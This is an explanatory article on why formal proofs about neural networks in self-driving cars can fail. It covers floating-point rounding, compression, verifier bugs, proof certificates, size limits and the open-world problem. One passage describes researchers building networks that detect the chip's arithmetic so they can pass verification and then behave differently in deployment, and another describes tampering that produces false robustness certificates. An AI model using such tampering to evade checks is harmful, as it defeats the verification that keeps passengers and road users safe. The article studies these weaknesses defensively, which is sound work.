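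No manufacturer or regulator appears to have answered him directly. Waymo had already accepted part of his point in August, when it wrote that billions of simulated miles can't replace the experience of operating without a human driver. It also argues on its safety data page that its cars regularly meet many difficult situations, and that its crash rate would be higher if they couldn't handle them.

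For common situations, real mileage can support a claim about the average crash rate without a list of every possible hazard, as long as future driving resembles past driving. Sifakis's statement is therefore too strong if "safe" means fewer crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. The statement is much more convincing for rare situations and for simulation, where the result depends on which situations the engineers included and how well they modelled them.

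Even a very long record can leave many situations unseen. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare hazard, each of which occurs on average once every 271.3 million miles. After driving that distance, a fleet would probably not have encountered about 370 of them, because each has a 37 per cent (e⁻¹) chance of not having appeared. Together, those 370 would occur about once every 730,000 miles. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week, as Waymo's does, would then encounter a new kind several times a week.

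Sifakis suggests verifying each kind of manoeuvre separately. He estimates that a self-driving car uses about 15 kinds, but says that their combinations are harder to verify. With 15 kinds, there are 3,375 possible sequences of three manoeuvres. Engineers would not have to check each sequence if every manoeuvre preserved the same invariant, and the highway proofs had such an invariant for positions and speeds. Nobody has found a comparable condition for everything a camera might see, so engineers still have to rely on testing for perception.

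## Why a correct proof can leave the car unsafe

A verifier analyzes a mathematical description of a network, but a car runs a program on a particular chip, and the two can give different outputs for the same image. The verifier may also have a bug. The network it checked may be far smaller than the one used in the car, and the road may contain something nobody thought to specify.

### Rounding and the order of additions

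Most proofs treat the numbers in a network as real numbers with unlimited digits. A chip keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds its terms. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and the car brakes if 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 is greater than 0.5. The exact total is 0.8, so a proof about real numbers shows that the car brakes. But if the chip adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each of the first two additions and gets a total of 0, so the car does not brake.

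| Order of addition | What the chip computes | Total | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100.4 becomes 100, twice, then 100 − 100 | 0 | No |
| The two small numbers first | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, then 100.8 becomes 101, then 101 − 100 | 1 | Yes |
| The two large numbers first | 100 − 100 = 0, then 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |

Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. In the faster 16-bit format, the same happens at 2,048. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine the results, so the order can change with the chip or an update to its software.

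Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point error can make a proof false. They trained two small image classifiers and used a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They ran each classifier with five standard methods of computing its layers, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor. For each test image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier only just reported that no small change could alter the answer. They then took the most dangerous image within the permitted range of changes and made tiny random changes to it.

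In 82 of 320 attempts, Jia and Rinard found a permitted image that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. One method, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. These figures don't show how often proofs fail in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looser straight-line bounds kept it from giving false proofs for the darkened images.

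Caution may not be enough if someone has tampered with the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a method that calculates a limit L on how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the image changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the answer. For three ordinarily trained networks, a search at the usual values of ε found no false certificates. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the next layer, much like the 100 and −100 in the example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within ε of the original that changed the answer. In a similar network for photographs of everyday objects, the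 search refuted 7.9 per cent of the certificates.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the chip's arithmetic, so they can pass verification and then behave differently in the car. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier could face this kind of tampering.

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the result and add that to the required lead. Suppose the lead is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, so the original check requires a lead above 0.36. If rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001 for any permitted image, the new check requires 0.362, because rounding may affect both the original and changed images. The network still passes. If rounding can change the lead by 0.1, the check requires 0.56 and the network fails. The method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted,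 and it rejected few correct ones except on the everyday objects. It covers only fully connected networks with simple units such as ReLUs.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a smooth activation function. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. This alone could invalidate a proof that a controller never brakes less for a closer obstacle.

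### Compressed networks

Engineers often compress a trained network by storing its weights with fewer digits, which creates a different network. In the earlier two-unit steering example, the output stays between −0.5 and 0, within the required limits of ±0.6. If compression rounds the second unit's offset from 0.5 down to 0, the output can reach −1. Compression in practice rounds much more finely, but engineers still have to prove the property for the compressed network, or prove a limit on how much compression can change the output.

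Compression can also make proofs more reliable. If a network uses only whole numbers, the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the totals fit in the chip's memory format. Jia and Rinard suggest using such networks so that the verifier's calculation matches the car's exactly. The German traffic-sign networks in the annual verification contest come close to this, since nearly all their weights are +1 or −1. But in the contest results discussed earlier, the winning tool found counterexamples for most of the tasks on these networks and proved none, so exact arithmetic evidently does not make a network robust.

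### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report no incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the winner, two from CORA and five from the runner-up, NeuralSAT. SobolBox had 55, but it tests carefully spaced samples and does not claim that its "proved" answers are sound. The contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one.

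Those counts depend on rounding too. Some counterexamples broke a property on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed breaking a property by up to a millionth, NeuralSAT's count rose to 17, CORA's to 20 and SobolBox's to 437, while a fourth tool, NNV, went from none to 19. It is debatable whether these extra cases are errors, but an engineer would not want a car's safety to depend on them.

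The contest can also miss errors, because it usually detects a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. If every tool makes the same mistake, they all get points for it. The SoundnessBench group of tasks addresses this with networks that have hidden counterexamples, which standard searches are unlikely to find. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these tasks probably has a bug.

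### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make proofs equally easy to check, a verifier can produce a proof certificate, which records each step of the proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

The two-unit example shows what such a record contains. To prove that the output y never falls below −0.6, the verifier considered each combination of units being on or off. When the first is off and the second is on, 2s is at most 1 and y = 0.5 − 2s. A violation would require 0.5 − 2s < −0.6, which means that 2s > 1.1. Adding the two conditions on 2s gives

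2s + 1.1 < 2s + 1

which is impossible. The certificate lists the conditions to combine in each case and the number to multiply each one by. A result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checking program only has to do the arithmetic, in exact fractions, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

Marabou, the solver from the specification-network and parking studies, can produce such certificates. Its first certificate checker had not been proved correct, so researchers have since built another in Imandra, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates from all contestants as a longer-term goal. Certificates for hard problems could become very large, because a verifier may split a single problem into millions of cases.

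A certificate protects against mistakes in the verifier's search, but not against engineers giving the verifier the wrong version of the network or a requirement that is vacuously true. Even careful research such as Murray's can leave a gap. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the robustness certificates come from separate Python code that nobody has formally verified.

### The size gap

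The networks in proofs about driving are much smaller than the largest driving models.

| Network | Size | What the verifier showed |
|---|---|---|
| Improved highway controller | 32 hidden units | Where it broke the distance rule |
| Controllers in the 2026 closed-loop comparison | Up to 1,000 units | Safe behaviour for a limited time |
| Largest camera network in the fog study | 101,888 ReLUs | Small average steering changes in low sun |
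| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same answer after small changes, sometimes to one pixel |
| Nvidia's Alpamayo, research version | 10 billion parameters | Apparently nothing yet |

A fully connected controller with 12 inputs and two layers of 500 units has about 256,000 weights, and Alpamayo has roughly 40,000 times as many. The comparison is only a rough guide because companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars. Those networks may also be smaller than the largest ones a company trains. Waymo, for example, runs smaller networks trained to imitate larger ones.

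The property being proved also matters. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verifiers can handle only a limited number of units or a limited number of varying inputs. For instance, the fog study varied one number per image, and some VGG16 tasks varied one pixel. Murray notes that researchers have recently applied the method based on L to models with billions of parameters. Such a certificate shows that an answer is stable near one image, but not that the answer is right or that the car will drive safely.

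One way to reduce the gap is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one and verify the small one. If the small network then drives the car, the proof applies directly, but the car may drive less well. If the large network drives, engineers need to know how far the two can differ. Suppose they prove that the small network always brakes at 3 m/s² or harder in a set of dangerous states, and find that the large one is within 0.5 m/s² of it in 99.9 per cent of test frames from those states. The large network then brakes at 2.5 m/s² or harder in about 99.9 per cent of similar frames. At ten frames a second, it could brake less hard than that once every 100 seconds spent in such states, on average, and these failures could all occur in the same emergency. Proving that the two networks never differ by more than 0.5 m/s² in those states would rule out these failures,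 but would require analysing the large network after all.

Another approach verifies only the last few layers. The early layers might reduce an image to 64 numbers, and the verifier could prove that the remaining layers choose a safe command for every combination within certain ranges. A simple monitor could trigger a fallback if a number went outside its range. This problem is much smaller, but the proof does not cover the layers that recognise what is on the road. If those layers give a pedestrian at dusk the same 64 numbers as an empty street, the verified layers will choose the command for an empty street, even though the proof is correct.

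Engineers can also design and train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce accuracy. The contest's vision transformers, for example, had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly in a test with ten classes. Easier verification may be worth the lost accuracy for a small controller that receives a few speeds and distances, but in a pedestrian detector, an extra error in every few images would almost certainly outweigh the benefit of a proof.

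### Safety in an open world

Unfamiliar situations would remain a problem even with a larger verifier. In the public exchange about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a machine-learning researcher argued that safety cannot be proved in an open world, where something new can always appear. A car has to recognise when it is uncertain so that it can drive cautiously. The researcher considered the problem of recognising uncertainty solved for random variation in familiar situations, but not for things the system has never encountered.

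To detect something new, a network has to represent it differently from familiar things. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the network produces for image x, and suppose a novelty detector looks only at that list. If x₁ shows a cyclist and x₂ shows someone on a new kind of electric vehicle, the network may give

h(x₁) = h(x₂)

The detector must then treat both images the same way, whatever threshold it uses. Developers can train the network to separate the kinds of object they know about, but they can't test it on unknown kinds. The researcher concluded that nobody can guarantee the network will separate unknown objects from known ones. Predicting movement raises a similar problem, because toddlers, kangaroos and riders of new vehicles can move in ways the car's software doesn't predict.

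The advocate of provable safety agreed that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general, but had claimed only that engineers could design cars that do not *cause* accidents. The advocate compared this to security software. A proof that a program has no memory errors is useful even though it doesn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

This reply works fairly well for unpredictable behaviour. If a person runs into the road from behind a van, the car may have driven responsibly even though it could not stop. The reply is much less convincing for perception errors. A car that hits an unfamiliar vehicle because it failed to recognise the vehicle has caused the accident in any ordinary sense. The narrower claim therefore still depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly, including objects that were not in its training data.

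Some safety checks don't depend on recognizing objects. The lidar certificate of Jackson and colleagues requires evidence that the space ahead is empty, so it rules out any large enough solid obstacle, even of a kind no one has seen before. It can't detect a closed lane or interpret a police officer's signal, because those depend on meaning as well as physical space. The open-world argument is therefore strongest for duties that require the car to interpret its surroundings.

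### Provable safety "modulo assumptions"

The researcher suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that a proof holds as long as its stated assumptions do. The advocate added the phrase to the article's title. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions.

A safety claim for a car following another might be that it will not hit the car ahead if that car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the distance estimate is within 10 per cent, and its own brakes achieve at least 4 m/s². Engineers can test each of these assumptions. An assumption such as "the perception system works correctly" is much less useful because it takes the hardest part of the problem for granted.

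Weaker assumptions usually have a drawback. For example, a car must keep a longer gap if the one ahead may brake harder. Engineers also have to measure how likely the assumptions are to hold, and keep measuring, because listing them reveals little about that. The researcher pointed out that safety can decline after release if budget cuts or staff turnover weaken the team that looks for new hazards. The assumptions could then become less reliable even though the proof hadn't changed.

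### The case that formal verification is overrated

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticises the broader hope that proofs will make AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on random inputs. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to researchers who claim too much for it.

One argument is that even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers to analyse usefully. Hatfield-Dodds adds that conclusions about real numbers are "completely irrelevant" to networks that compute with rounded numbers. Murray's results suggest that this second claim is too strong, since Murray's search found no false certificates for ordinary networks at the usual values of ε. The argument about size still holds for the properties that matter most in driving.

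A second argument is that proving a system safe in a model of its environment still leaves people to show that the model is accurate, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proof only moves the problem. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or wouldn't happen. One example is a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA-synthesis machines are safe for humans, which would take knowledge of biology that nobody has.

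Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI-written, formally verified software could replace learned systems. Ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some learned parts would remain. In a car, these would almost certainly include perception.

The best answer to the second argument is that moving the problem can make it easier. Measuring a car's fatal accident rate takes billions of kilometres of driving, whereas engineers can measure braking and distance errors much sooner. Scientists also understand the physics of braking far better than the effects of DNA on the human body. Threat modelling is necessary, but a person is unlikely to list every dangerous combination of speeds and distances. In the highway study, the verifier found thousands of these combinations for a network that had passed every trial in which the vehicle ahead braked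 hard.

Defenders can answer the argument about size by verifying a checker instead of the main network. In the highway trials, a simple monitor prevented every crash without any proof about the network's weights, but it received exact positions from the simulator. If a car has to estimate those positions from camera images, defenders still need a reliable limit on perception errors, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that limit.

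### Objections to all proofs and objections to learned parts

Many of these problems also affect proofs about ordinary engineering. Flight software rounds its numbers, verifiers for hand-written code have bugs, and a calculation for a bridge can assume too little wind. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of the difficulties they discuss also occur in conventional systems, but consider them more pressing when a system makes decisions with little human oversight. Anyone who rejects a proof about a car simply because it has assumptions would also have to reject proofs about bridges and aircraft.

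Size makes both ordinary software and neural networks harder to verify, but the problem is worse for neural networks. Programmers divide ordinary software into parts with separate purposes, so engineers can specify and verify one part at a time. The layers of a trained network rarely have separate purposes that anyone can state, so a verifier usually has to analyze them together.

The lack of a complete specification is mainly a problem for learned parts, because engineers use machine learning for tasks they can't specify. Bensalem and colleagues also argue that a perfect learned model is unlikely to exist for a real application, because failures are so easy to find. Littlewood and Rushby's argument relies on the checker probably having no faults, so it is of little use for a learned checker, and engineers have to measure how often the checker misses the controller's errors. Bensalem and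 colleagues therefore recommend statistical guarantees for learned parts.

A hand-written detector would also fail on unfamiliar objects. But an engineer could read its rules and see, for instance, that it recognises only vehicles with at least two wheels. The engineer can't read such a limit from a neural network's weights, and so may not discover it until the car encounters an object the network fails to recognise.
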